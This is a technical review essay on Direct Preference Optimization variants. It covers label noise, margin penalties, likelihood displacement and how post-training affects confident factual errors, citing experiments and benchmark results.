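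Real margins are much less informative than that. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, swapped the labels on 10%, 20% or 30% of about 20,000 UltraFeedback pairs and trained a version of Qwen2.5-1.5B on them. Their method flags pairs whose relative margin contradicts the label by more than a set amount. Of the flagged pairs, 24%, 40% and 50% really had swapped labels. The trained policies ranked between 61% and 64% of held-out pairs correctly, for which the formula predicts 17%, 30% and 40%. To match the observed shares, the policy would have to be right on 70% to 74% of the pairs where it held a firm view. Confidence therefore made the policy more reliable, but only modestly. (These shares count every unswapped label as correct, although UltraFeedback has errors of its own, so the true share of bad labels was probably higher.)

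A negative relative margin usually means that training on other pairs has pushed the policy away from this label, which is some evidence that the label is inconsistent with the rest of the data. A negative absolute margin is weaker evidence of this, because it may be negative only because the preferred answer is long.

According to Roitman, most real annotation has an error rate between 5% and 20%. For a policy that is right on 65% of pairs, label errors would make up between 9% and 32% of its disagreements with the labels, so the penalty would mostly act on real mistakes. The penalty is most likely to help when a weak policy trains on careful labels, for instance where someone could check the answers, and most likely to do harm when a strong policy trains on carelessly made ones. The harm will be concentrated in the pairs with the most negative margins.

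### What contradictory labels do to the optimum

A label can also be "wrong" because people disagree. Suppose a share $q$ of annotators prefer answer A to answer B, and the dataset contains their labels in that proportion. Let $m$ be the relative margin in favour of A. The labels that favour B see the same margin with its sign reversed, so when $m$ is positive the penalty applies to them. The average loss is

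$$-q \log\sigma(m) + (1-q)\big[-\log\sigma(-m) + \lambda m^2\big]$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\sigma(m) + 2\lambda(1-q)\,m = q$$

Without the penalty, the condition reduces to $\sigma(m) = q$, so plain DPO reproduces the annotators' split. For a 90% split, it settles at a margin of 2.20. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the condition becomes $\sigma(m) + 0.1m = 0.9$, which gives a margin of about 1.24 and an implied preference of 78%.

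| Annotators who prefer A | DPO margin | Margin with penalty | Implied preference with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 0.15 | 54% |
| 90% | 2.20 | 1.24 | 78% |
| 99% | 4.60 | 3.14 | 96% |

The penalty shrinks the margin but never reverses the majority's order, because at $m=0$ the left side is always 0.5, which is below $q$. A linear penalty of the same strength shrinks the margin less when the majority is strong, giving 1.73 at 90%, but it holds the margin at exactly zero whenever the majority is smaller than two thirds.

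As an estimate of what people prefer, 78% is simply a distortion of 90%. It is even further off if everyone really prefers A and the other 10% of labels are slips. Robust DPO (rDPO), a method for a known error rate, moves the optimum in the opposite direction. Roitman gives its loss as

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_w,y_l) - \varepsilon\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(y_l,y_w)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

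With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1 and a 90% split, the terms from the contrary labels cancel on average in rDPO. This leaves the loss for a unanimous preference, so the margin has no finite optimum. The same split of labels leads to a margin of 1.24 under the penalty and 2.20 under DPO, while under rDPO the margin keeps growing.

The penalty may still be useful where a tenth of users would dislike the result, because it keeps the policy closer to the reference model. With beta at 0.1, it cuts the shift on the 90% pair from 22 nats to 12. A larger beta would also reduce the shift, but on every pair, whereas the penalty does so only where labels conflict. However, the penalty has the same effect whether the conflict comes from a minority taste or a careless click, and only the taste justifies caution. A developer who needs the implied probabilities to be meaningful shouldn't use it. For one who only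 cares which answer the policy favours, the shrinkage is probably harmless.

Most datasets have one label per pair, so this averaging has to happen across similar pairs. A policy with enough capacity can instead memorise each label, including the wrong ones, and the penalty then makes it memorise them faster.

### Methods that discount disagreement

Several methods do the opposite of the penalty and give badly misranked pairs less weight. *FocalPO* multiplies the DPO loss by a power of the implied probability $p = \sigma(m)$:

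$$\mathcal{L} = -p^{\gamma} \log p, \qquad \gamma = 0.05$$

Differentiating the loss gives each pair a weight of $p^\gamma(1-p)(1+\gamma \log p)$. At a margin of −3 this weight is 0.69, compared with 0.95 for DPO, and at −6 it is 0.52, compared with 1.00. The weight peaks near a margin of −2.3, so moderately misranked pairs still get more weight than correctly ranked ones. The motive was Chen and colleagues' finding that DPO seldom corrects misranked pairs, not label noise. That finding suggests that effort spent on those pairs is wasted.

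On AlpacaEval 2.0, Llama-3-8B-Instruct had a length-controlled win rate of 54.7% with FocalPO and 48.2% with DPO. For a Mistral 7B model, the rates were 22.5% and 20.6%. On Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, FocalPO's gains over DPO were 1.5 points for the Llama model and 0.7 for the Mistral model. *FocalPO* also reports a run with the reverse emphasis, which multiplied the loss by $1-p$ and did worse than DPO.

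That run mostly took weight away from easy pairs and added almost none to severe errors. Its pair weight is 0.03 at a reward margin of +2, compared with 0.12 for DPO, and 1.01 at −6, almost the same as DPO's. The outcome fits the poor result Yao and colleagues got when they cut off the loss on well-ranked pairs. The run did not test a penalty added on top of DPO, so it is not direct evidence against penalising confident mistakes.

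Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, propose gamma-PO, which gives each pair its own target:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m - \gamma_i)$$

The target $\gamma_i$ is higher for pairs that already have a large positive margin and lower for pairs with margins near or below zero. Applied to SimPO, gamma-PO raised the average of the AlpacaEval 2.0 and Arena-Hard scores by 2.1 to 5.8 points on four models. But it hardly affects confident mistakes. With Llama, the targets ranged from about 2.75 to 4.5. At a margin of $m = -6$, the pair weight, $\sigma(\gamma_i - m)$, is above 0.999 at either end of that range. The weight of a severe error still cannot exceed 1, but gamma-PO does not reduce it.

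Reliability-Weighted DPO (RW-DPO), the method of Luo and colleagues, goes much further. It gives each label a reliability $w$ between 0 and 1 and models the chance of seeing that label as

$$\tfrac{1}{2} + \big(w - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\tanh(m/2)$$

At $w=1$ this is $\sigma(m)$, and the loss is ordinary DPO. At $w=\tfrac12$ the pair has no effect on training, and below $\tfrac12$ it pushes the policy towards the opposite order. Training alternates between updating the policy and updating the reliabilities $w$. A penalty for lowering $w$ keeps it at exactly 1 for every pair that the policy ranks as labelled or contradicts only mildly. Beyond a cut-off, $w$ falls as the contradiction grows.

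With the settings used for the language model, the reliability $w$ could not fall below about 0.54, so the method reduced the influence of suspicious labels but never reversed them. At that reliability, a pair with a margin of −3 has a pair weight of about 0.01, compared with 0.95 under DPO and 3.95 under DPO with the quadratic penalty.

A pair can also be correctly labelled but matter little. *Reward-Weighted Preference Optimization for Selective Combinatorial Optimization Problems* describes two pairs. In the first, the model prefers the worse option by 50 nats, but the options differ in value by only 0.01 units. In the second, the model is nearly tied between options that differ by 10 units. The logistic loss gives the pairs weights of 0.92 and 0.50, respectively. With the paper's scaled margin and lambda at 0.5, the quadratic penalty raises the first pair's weight to 3.42 and leaves the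 second's at 0.50.

The paper's remedy weights each pair's loss by adding one to a constant times the pair's reward gap, then dividing the sum by the average gap in the batch. If the batch held just these two pairs and the constant were 0.5, the weights would be 0.93 and 1.00. The method requires the exact value of each solution, which is easy to get in routing and knapsack problems. For language models, a developer would have to use ratings instead. UltraFeedback includes a score for every response, so a developer could scale a margin penalty by the score gap, although an error in the scores would then affect both the label and the weight.

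### What discounting costs

A rule that favours the policy over the label also preserves the policy's errors. If the policy has confidently learned a preference backwards, RW-DPO reduces the weight of the labels that could correct it. In the run with 10% of labels swapped, RW-DPO flagged about 13% of all pairs, and three quarters of the flagged pairs had unswapped labels.

Policies make many such errors. Chen and colleagues found that the ranking accuracy of tuned models was 19 to 59 percentage points below what perfect training on the true preferences would give. Some of that shortfall comes from the length of the answers, but a policy this inaccurate is still an unreliable check on its own training data.

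Discounting labels can also reinforce a model's early mistakes. In *PLC-DPO*, Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026) treat each label as a mixture of correct, reversed and uninformative, in proportions that depend on the current margin. They acknowledge this risk, and also that the margin can mislead when the policy and the reference model share a systematic error. Their method therefore begins with ordinary DPO and introduces corrections gradually. When they removed both this delay and the check on confidence, the average win rate against DPO over four test sets fell from 59.0% to 48.9%.

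Luo and colleagues identify two further limits. The first is that a single label reveals little. Even someone who knew the true difference in reward, $d$, and beforehand thought the label equally likely to be reversed or not, would misjudge which it was with probability $1/(1+e^{|d|})$. That is 27% at a difference of 1 and 5% at a difference of 3, so no method can reliably detect wrong labels on close pairs.

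RW-DPO is also limited by its starting point, because it judges labels using a policy that has learned from them. This can work if annotators err at random, since the errors roughly cancel, but if they err in a consistent direction, the initial policy learns their bias. RW-DPO then starts with that bias and tends to keep it. In simulations where the errors depended on an irrelevant feature of the answers and affected 40% of labels, none of the methods recovered the true preference.

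Training can also rely on neither the label nor the model. *Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proposes a method that keeps the policy close to its starting point where the preference data are untrustworthy and lets it learn from the labels elsewhere. This limits the damage from bad labels, but it doesn't correct any mistakes the starting model makes in those regions.

### Trials with deliberately flipped labels

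Luo and colleagues ran the most informative trial. They trained policies with five methods for two epochs, using three random seeds for each method. A reward model then compared the policies' answers to 2,000 prompts with those from DPO trained on the original labels. A win rate of 50% means the policy did as well as DPO with no swapped labels. The baseline cDPO smooths every label by the error rate, and both cDPO and rDPO were given the true rate. The last column shows the share of held-out pairs that the policy ranked correctly, judged by their original labels.

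| Method | Win rate, no flips (%) | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped | Ranking accuracy at 30% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0 | 45.9 | 41.7 | 34.5 | 65.3 |
| rDPO | – | 49.4 | 46.6 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| cDPO | – | 43.9 | 36.6 | 29.9 | 66.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8 | 53.7 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 61.0 |
| RW-DPO | 52.8 | 53.4 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 61.2 |

The discounting methods, RW-DPO and PLC-DPO, produced clearly better answers than DPO by the judge's standard. As the share of flipped labels rose to 30%, DPO's answer quality fell by more than 15 points, while theirs did not fall. Their ranking accuracy, however, was about four points lower than DPO's. They produced better answers despite leaving more pairs misranked, which is discouraging for a penalty meant to correct misranked pairs.

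It is less clear that the gains came from finding bad labels. Both methods beat DPO by about three or four points even when no labels were flipped. Luo and colleagues calculated that 26% to 51% of RW-DPO's total correction fell on flipped pairs, depending on the flip rate. For PLC-DPO the share was 10%, 20% and 30%, exactly what spreading the corrections at random would give, yet it performed just as well. Luo and colleagues had to reconstruct PLC-DPO's corrections from the final policy, which may have memorised some flipped labels, and Cho and colleagues report better detection in their own runs. Even so, part of the benefit probably comes from pushing less hard on disputed pairs, whether or not their labels are wrong.

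In their own test, Cho and colleagues flipped between 5% and 30% of labels and compared each policy with DPO trained on clean labels. With 30% flipped, PLC-DPO won 61.9% of comparisons, a filtering method called ROPO won 56.9%, and gamma-PO won 31.3%. Each score comes from a single run on 80 prompts, so it has a standard error of five or six points, but the gap between PLC-DPO and gamma-PO is far larger.

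In gamma-PO's own noise test, with Mistral-7B-Instruct and 20% of labels flipped, the gamma-PO version of SimPO averaged 24.7 over the three benchmark scores and plain SimPO averaged 23.1. Without flips, the averages were 29.0 and 26.9, so the noise lowered gamma-PO's average by 4.3 points and SimPO's by 3.8. Sun and colleagues take gamma-PO's higher score under noise as evidence of robustness, but it also scored higher without noise, and its larger drop shows that it was not more robust than SimPO in this test.

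None of these trials included a one-sided quadratic penalty. The closest substitute is IPO, whose two-sided squared loss also gives misranked pairs a weight that grows with the error. *ROPO* (2024) reports that flipping 20% of labels lowered DPO's win rate by 14.4 points, IPO's by 5.0 and that of ROPO, the paper's own method, by at most 2.4. IPO's smaller drop than DPO's suggests that the growing weight is not disastrous with noisy labels. Among the fifth of pairs with the highest DPO loss, about 34% had flipped labels and the rest had their original labels.

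The IPO result is evidence against the simplest version of the objection, that a steep slope on misranked pairs is enough to ruin a run. It supports the quadratic penalty less strongly, because IPO also stops raising a margin once it reaches the target, which limits how far the policy can go in fitting a wrong label. The one-sided penalty raises a mislabelled pair's margin to zero with the same growing force, and DPO then keeps raising it, which moves the policy further in the wrong direction.

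## How the margin can improve while both answers become less likely

A policy can also get worse on a correctly labelled pair, because the margin is the difference between two log-probabilities and can rise while both fall.

Suppose the reference model gives the preferred answer a log-probability of −100 and the rejected answer −90. After training, the policy gives them −110 and −130. The absolute margin has risen from −10 to +20. With beta at 0.1, the relative margin has risen from 0 to +3 and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05. Yet the preferred answer's log-probability has fallen by ten nats, so the policy is about 22,000 times less likely to write it than before.

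This is likelihood displacement, in which the preferred answer becomes less likely during training even though the margin improves. A margin penalty does not correct this here, because both margins are now positive and the penalty is zero. Guo, Li and Chen (2025) point out in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types* that adding the same constant to both log-probabilities leaves the DPO loss unchanged. The policy could just as well have ended with log-probabilities of −10 and −30, or of −210 and −230.

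Real runs show the same pattern. *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) trained GPT-2 Medium on 100 pairs for 1,000 epochs. The average log-probability of the preferred answers fell from −247 to −308 and that of the rejected ones from −259 to −437, so the average absolute margin grew from 12 to 129 nats. Training for that many epochs is unusual, but the effect also appears in shorter runs. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (Mouiche and Bahi, 2026) trained several models with DPO for five or six epochs on Anthropic's dialogue data. With Pythia-410M, the preferred answers lost 11.9 nats and the rejected ones 26.4. The preferred answers lost 6.2 nats with Qwen1.5-7B but only 0.06 with LLaMA-7B, a model of the same size.

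### Where the lost probability goes

The probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to one, so when both answers in a pair become less likely, other answers must gain probability. The two answers in the example started with almost no probability ($e^{-90}$ is about $10^{-39}$), so losing those exact strings hardly matters. The damage occurs because answers share parameters, so an update that makes a stored answer 22,000 times less likely usually also changes the probabilities of similar answers that the policy might actually write.

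Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call displacement benign if the answers that gain probability are as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They trained models to give one-token answers to a single prompt, which asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. IPO gave similar results, so a squared loss did not prevent the problem. They also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4% because probability moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers.

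When a training step lowers the probability of one output, most of the lost probability moves to the output that was already most likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect. It is stronger if the lowered output was already improbable. In the Pythia run, the log-probability of the model's top choice rose by 5.9 while the rest of the distribution fell by 24.8. The output that gains probability may therefore resemble the greedy answer that Sun's method penalises.

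DPO's loss does not discourage both answers from becoming less likely. Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) prove in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* that the same loss also follows from a version of the RLHF objective that penalises drift from the reference model only on answers in the dataset. The penalty for each answer is proportional to $t \log t$, where $t$ is the policy's probability divided by the reference model's. It is lowest at $t = 1/e$ rather than at $t = 1$, where the two models agree. If some answer outside the pair has at least as high a reward as both answers in it, which is nearly always true, the best policy for this objective gives each answer in the pair at most $1/e$ (about 37%) of its probability under the reference model.

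A modest fall in the preferred answers' likelihood is not necessarily a fault, however. Developers often fine-tune the reference model on the preferred answers before DPO, so those answers resemble the reference model's own samples. *From r to Q* (2024) points out that any policy that differs from the reference model must then give them a lower log-probability on average. *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization* attributes much of the change in likelihood to a small set of outlier tokens, which helps explain how the model's answers can improve while the preferred ones become less likely.

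### Why the two answers move together

The usual explanation is gradient entanglement, from *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment*. With $g_w$ and $g_l$ again as the gradients of the two log-probabilities, a small DPO step on one pair changes the log-probabilities by about

$$\text{preferred:}\quad \eta\,\beta\, w(m)\,\big(\lVert g_w\rVert^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\big)$$
$$\text{rejected:}\quad \eta\,\beta\, w(m)\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l - \lVert g_l\rVert^2\big)$$

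The inner product $g_w \cdot g_l$ is large when the two gradients are long and point in similar directions. If it exceeds $\lVert g_w\rVert^2$, the preferred answer becomes less likely. Suppose the squared lengths are 10 for the preferred answer and 60 for the rejected one, and the inner product is 20. The changes for the preferred and rejected answers are then in the ratio −10 to −40, as in the example at the start of this section. The change in the margin is proportional to $\lVert g_w - g_l\rVert^2$, so the margin always improves. The paper found that the rejected answer often has the larger gradient, which explains why both answers fall more often than both rise.

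Shared tokens make the inner product large. Suppose the preferred answer is "It has a positive sentiment based on my judgement" and the rejected answer is the same sentence with "negative". Training makes "positive" more likely and "negative" less likely, as intended. The words that follow are the same in both answers, so training raises their probability in one context and lowers it in a nearly identical one. The paper proves, in a simplified model, that these words become less likely in the preferred answer if they are less predictable after the rejected token, because a less predictable token has a larger gradient. The longer the shared ending, the more the preferred answer's probability falls. When GPT-2 small was trained on sentiment labels, the preferred answer's log-probability rose only when each answer was a single token, and it fell further with a long shared ending than with a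 short one.

Shared tokens can't fully explain displacement, because "No" and "Never" have none in common. Razin and colleagues trace displacement to similarity in the model's internal representations. To score a pair, they sum each answer's representations, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the preferred answer's sum. This score has the same form as the bracket for the preferred answer above, with the sign reversed and representations in place of gradients. Removing high-scoring pairs from the refusal data prevented the drop in refusals more effectively than adding a supervised loss on the preferred answers.

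Lowering the rejected answer's probability is also often the easier way to reduce the loss, because a log-probability can fall without limit but can't rise above zero. *Rethinking DPO* illustrates this with a reference model that gives the preferred answer 40% and the rejected answer 10%. The preferred answer can gain at most 0.9 nats, whereas driving the rejected answer's probability towards zero minimises the loss almost regardless of the preferred answer's probability. A long answer with a log-probability of −100 has much more room to rise, so the size of the gradients probably matters more than the upper limit.

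### What a quadratic penalty could add

Both changes in the formulas above contain the pair weight $w(m)$. A quadratic penalty on the relative margin raises this weight, so it enlarges both changes without altering their signs. At a relative margin of −6 with $\lambda = 0.5$, the weight rises from 1 to 7. If a DPO step would lower the preferred answer's log-probability by 0.01 nats, the same step with the penalty would lower it by 0.07 nats.

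Larger steps do not by themselves increase the total displacement, because the policy needs fewer of them to reach a given margin. In the example, the preferred answer loses a third of a nat for each nat the absolute margin gains, with or without the penalty. The penalty adds to the total displacement if it moves the margin further than DPO would have, as it is meant to do on badly misranked pairs. If DPO would leave a pair at an absolute margin of −47 nats and a penalty on that margin raises it to zero, the preferred answer loses about 16 more nats at the same rate.

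This is inferred from the gradient, not measured, but the theory of Razin and colleagues covers any loss that is a convex, differentiable function of the margin and slopes downwards at the starting point. DPO with this penalty meets those conditions.

However, a margin penalty may not add much to the squeezing effect. The effect is strongest when the rejected answer is already improbable, and *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that process images as well as text, attributes it to these "easy negatives". The policy already ranks most pairs with easy negatives correctly, so the penalty on them is zero. The penalty may still increase entanglement on misranked pairs.

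### Penalties that guard the likelihood itself

DPO-Positive, which acts only when the preferred answer has fallen below its reference probability, subtracts its penalty from the relative margin:

$$-\log\sigma\big(m - \rho\,\max(0,\,-\beta\, s(y_w))\big)$$

Here $s(y_w)$ is the change in the preferred answer's log-probability from the reference model, and $\rho$ is the strength of the penalty. In the example, $s(y_w)$ is −10, so with $\rho = 50$ the penalty is also 50. The quantity inside the sigmoid drops from +3 to −47, and the loss rises from 0.05 to 47. The slope on the preferred answer is now 51 times the slope on the rejected one, which is more than enough to reverse the fall in the preferred answer's probability.

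*Rethinking DPO* objects that the penalty becomes substantial only when the preferred answer's probability is close to zero. This objection seems too harsh when the penalty strength is 50, since a fall from 40% to 30% then subtracts 1.4 from the margin. The paper's better objection is that the loss still reaches its minimum when the rejected answer's probability goes to zero. DPO-Positive discourages a fall in the preferred answer's probability but does not limit how far training lowers the rejected answer's.

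Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Minor DPO reject penalty to increase training robustness*, limit that push directly. Their method, MinorDPO, ignores any fall of the rejected answer below its reference probability:

$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\, s(y_w) - \beta\,\max(0,\, s(y_l))\big)$$

In the example, the rejected answer's fall of 40 nats no longer reduces the loss. The quantity inside the sigmoid is −1 and the loss is 1.31, which the policy can reduce only by making the preferred answer more likely. Since $s(y_l)$ starts at zero, MinorDPO pushes a rejected answer down only after training on other answers has made it more likely than it was at the start. For most of a run, MinorDPO may therefore behave much like supervised training on the preferred answers, with a gradient that shrinks as those answers become more likely.

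The table compares these gates with margin gates, using the example's values after training.

| Method | Condition | Effect when it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the relative margin | $m < 0$ | Pushes the two answers further apart | Off (+3) |
| Penalty on the absolute margin | $\Delta_\theta < 0$ | Pushes the two answers further apart | Off (+20) |
| DPO-Positive | $s(y_w) < 0$ | Pushes the preferred answer up | On (−10) |
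| MinorDPO | $s(y_l) < 0$ | Stops pushing the rejected answer down | On (−40) |

Xie and colleagues compared DPO, DPO-Positive and MinorDPO by training Qwen1.5-7B-Chat on pairs of similar mathematical solutions and testing it on GSM8K. MinorDPO scored highest at both learning rates. At the higher learning rate and a beta of 0.04 or less, the DPO model repeated tokens so badly that the researchers could not evaluate it. DPO-Positive sometimes failed in the same way at a beta of 0.02. The trial used one model and one test, on data where displacement is especially likely, so it doesn't show that MinorDPO is better in general.

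MinorDPO combines poorly with a margin penalty. When the margin is negative, the penalty pushes the rejected answer down again, even if it is already below its reference probability. DPO-Positive is a better match. At a relative margin of −6, a quadratic penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ changes the ratio of the two slopes from 51:1 to 57:7. The preferred answer in the example needs a ratio above 2:1 to rise, so it would still rise.

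### Recent remedies

*SLIME* always applies an anchor, a supervised loss that raises the preferred answer's average log-probability per token. It also adds a penalty that grows as tokens in the rejected answer become improbable, which stops their probabilities from collapsing. With Gemma3-4B, the full method scored 6.15 on MT-Bench, a ten-point test of conversation, compared with 5.15 for DPO. Removing the rejected-token penalty lowered the score to 5.74, and removing the anchor lowered it to 5.21, eliminating most of the gain over DPO. The paper reports no likelihoods, so it doesn't show whether the anchor helped by reducing displacement. With Llama3.2-3B, DPO scored slightly higher than SLIME on Arena-Hard (11.1 against 9.7).

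A developer can add such an anchor to DPO and a margin penalty, but its strength is hard to set. Let $\mu$ be the weight on the preferred answer's summed log-probability. The anchor adds $\eta\mu\lVert g_w\rVert^2$ to the change in that log-probability, so the preferred answer stops falling when

$$\mu \ge \beta\, w(m)\left(\frac{g_w\!\cdot g_l}{\lVert g_w\rVert^2} - 1\right)$$

The bracket equals 1 in the example. At a relative margin of −6 and a beta of 0.1, plain DPO needs a $\mu$ of 0.1, and DPO with the quadratic penalty needs 0.7. An anchor of 0.7 would dominate training on ordinary pairs, where DPO's slope is 0.05 or less. *Rethinking DPO* warns that a dominant supervised term can pull the policy far from the reference model. When Yuan and colleagues added a supervised loss to DPO, the best of five weights between 0.01 and 0.5 was 0.03. Their loss values suggest that they averaged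 over tokens, which would put that weight on a different scale from $\mu$. A gated penalty like DPO-Positive's avoids much of this conflict because it acts only on preferred answers that have become less likely.

Mouiche and Bahi's method, Gate-DPO, instead weakens the downward push on the rejected answer. It multiplies $s(y_l)$ by a factor that falls from nearly 1 towards 0 as that answer's typical token probability drops below about 10%. If the rejected answer in the example has 50 tokens, the factor falls from 0.96 to 0.22 during training. The effective margin is then about −0.1 instead of +3, so the pair's weight is 0.53 instead of 0.05, and most of that weight goes towards making the preferred answer more likely.

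On Pythia-410M, Gate-DPO turned the 11.9-nat loss into a gain of 1.2 or 1.3 nats, depending on how it measured token probability. The margin grew by less than 9 nats, compared with 14.5 under DPO. The preferred answers gained in all eight combinations of model and dataset. The evidence that this produces better answers is weaker, because the judges compared responses to only 30 prompts. Gate-DPO looks like the easiest of these methods to combine with a margin penalty, as long as the penalty also uses the gated margin. If a misranked pair's rejected answer is still fairly probable, the factor stays near 1 and the penalty works as usual.

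*AdaDPO* (Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different imbalance. If the policy gives the preferred answer a probability of 10% and the rejected answer 2%, raising the preferred answer's probability slightly reduces the DPO loss only a fifth as much as lowering the rejected answer's by the same amount. AdaDPO corrects this by multiplying beta for the preferred answer by a factor that depends on how training has changed the two answers' probabilities. With Llama-3-8B-Instruct, its best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 was 48.3%, compared with 46.4% for DPO, and it beat DPO in 13 of 16 combinations of beta and learning rate. On Arena-Hard, AdaDPO scored 41.5% and DPO 42.9%, a difference within the margin of error.

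Chen, Ciobanu and colleagues did not test whether AdaDPO reduces displacement, and the formula suggests it would help least where a margin penalty acts. AdaDPO multiplies the preferred answer's beta by a factor that is above 1 when the policy has moved a pair in the right direction and below 1 when it has moved the pair in the wrong direction. The version they tested averages over tokens, so for two 300-token answers with a relative margin of −3 at a beta of 0.1, the factor is 0.90. Without that averaging, the factor would be practically zero, and the DPO term would act almost entirely by making the rejected answer less likely.

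## Whether fewer ranking errors mean fewer confident falsehoods

A margin penalty acts on stored pairs of answers, so it will reduce confident falsehoods in a model's new answers only if four conditions hold. The answers in a pair must differ in truth and not only in style, and the labels must favour the true one. What the policy learns must carry over to new questions, and the falsehoods it would otherwise write must resemble the rejected answers in the dataset.

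### A factual pair and a style pair

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a pair that differs only in truth. To a question about which Act introduced cyberstalking offences, the preferred answer names the Crimes (Stalking) Act 2003, the rejected one names the Crimes Amendment Act 2001, and the rest of the sentence is identical. The entanglement pair, by contrast, differs mainly in style.

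Suppose training has moved the policy ten nats towards the rejected response on both pairs, so that with beta at 0.1 each has a relative margin of −1. A quadratic penalty with $\lambda = 0.5$ raises the weight of both pairs from 0.73 to 1.73, because the formula doesn't depend on whether the preferred response is true. The policy learns to favour the right Act over the wrong one on the legal pair, but on the entanglement pair it learns to favour the magic-coins response, which makes an accurate statement less likely.

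The factual lesson is itself narrow. Even a penalty on the absolute margin falls to zero once the two Acts are equally likely. The policy might then give each of them a probability of 2% and a third, equally wrong Act 90%, so it would confidently name the third Act without being penalised.

Pairs that reward abstention are more promising. In another of the legal examples, the question is what sentence the accused received, and the documents don't contain the answer. The preferred response states that the information is missing, while the rejected one gives a made-up sentence of five years' imprisonment. Training on such a pair makes the model more likely to respond that it doesn't know, which could make any made-up punishment less likely, not just the one in the dataset.

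### Training on pairs that differ in truth

Franzone and colleagues built a dataset of such pairs by having four language models answer 100 questions on the criminal law of Victoria, Australia, using retrieved passages. In half the cases, they removed the passage containing the answer. A judge model then labelled each response, and a fixed rule turned the labels into 1,220 preference pairs. When the passage was missing, the rule ranked abstaining above any attempt to answer.

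Ordinary DPO on these pairs raised Ministral-8B's ranking accuracy on held-out pairs only from 59.3% to 61.9%. Abstentions tend to be shorter than invented answers, and complete answers longer than incomplete ones, so length was confounded with truth. Rewriting refusals and rejected answers to make the lengths more similar raised accuracy to 81.8%, and adding general pairs about the use of retrieved documents raised it to 84.9%. A model can therefore learn mostly style even from pairs carefully labelled for truth.

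Transfer to American law was uneven. Ministral-8B improved from 54.2% to 70.4% on questions about housing statutes. Before training it had answered "yes" to nearly all of them, and afterwards it got 61% right when the correct answer was "yes" and 74% right when it was "no". On bar exam questions it gained 4.3 points, well within the uncertainty of the test. Two Qwen3.5 models gained at most 2.6 points on either test.

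Franzone and colleagues scored only stored answers, so they did not test whether better ranking leads the trained models to write more truthful answers. Their study does support constructing pairs carefully, and it offers some support for transfer.

### How post-training changes confident errors

In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) did measure written answers. They asked models 22,267 factual questions from two public collections, PopQA and TriviaQA, and had them write the most probable token at each step. They counted a wrong answer as a confident error if the geometric mean of its token probabilities was at least 0.95. A wrong two-token answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.92 just qualifies. Unlike a confident mistake, a confident error is an answer the model itself wrote.

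The table compares five base models, which have had no post-training, with their tuned versions. The last column, calculated from the paper's counts, shows the share of high-confidence answers that were wrong.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, tuned | Increase | Wrong share of confident answers, base → tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14× | 4% → 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35× | 3% → 26% |
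| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 16× | 3% → 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10× | 3% → 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 20× | 4% → 23% |

Two annotators checked 500 of the confident errors and confirmed 493 as real falsehoods. One tuned model, for instance, named Guillermo del Toro as the director of *Star Wars*. When the researchers sampled ten new answers with some randomness, 68% of the errors recurred, so asking again would rarely expose them.

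Tuning clearly increases confident errors, but the size of the increase is less certain. In a separate analysis in the same paper, on the same questions, Qwen3-8B made 92 confident errors before tuning and 924 after, a tenfold increase instead of a 35-fold one. Huang and colleagues also gave the tuned models bare questions without the chat format, to test whether the format was responsible. They attribute most of the increase to the changed weights, but their counts fit this poorly, since removing the format eliminated about half of the increase for Mistral-7B, two thirds for Qwen3-8B and 85% for LLaMA-3-8B. Still, even without the format, every tuned model made at least four times as many confident errors as its base model.

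To see which stage of training was responsible, they followed Tülu 3, an open model whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage. The base model made 63 confident errors. The count rose to 258 after supervised fine-tuning, 621 after DPO and 852 after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. DPO added the most confident errors, but it also added roughly 1,800 confident correct answers. Each stage made the model more certain in general, including about some false answers.

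### The argument from unbounded margins

Huang and colleagues blame the shape of the DPO loss. DPO's pair weight never quite reaches zero, so widening the margin always lowers the loss. If the model doesn't know a fact, the reference model gives both answers about the same low probability. They argue that training then lowers the loss by making the policy's scores more extreme, until the first token of its answer is almost certain.

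The point about the pair weight is correct, but the rest of the argument is weaker. A margin can also grow because the rejected answer becomes less likely, as in likelihood displacement, without the preferred answer approaching certainty. The theorem applies only to questions in the training pairs, and only one test question overlapped with those, so any effect on the other test questions must come from generalisation.

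Their remedy, Bounded Dynamic Margin DPO, puts a ceiling on the relative margin:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(\min(m,\, M)\big), \qquad M = M_0\, e^{-\gamma H/\ln|\mathcal{V}|}$$

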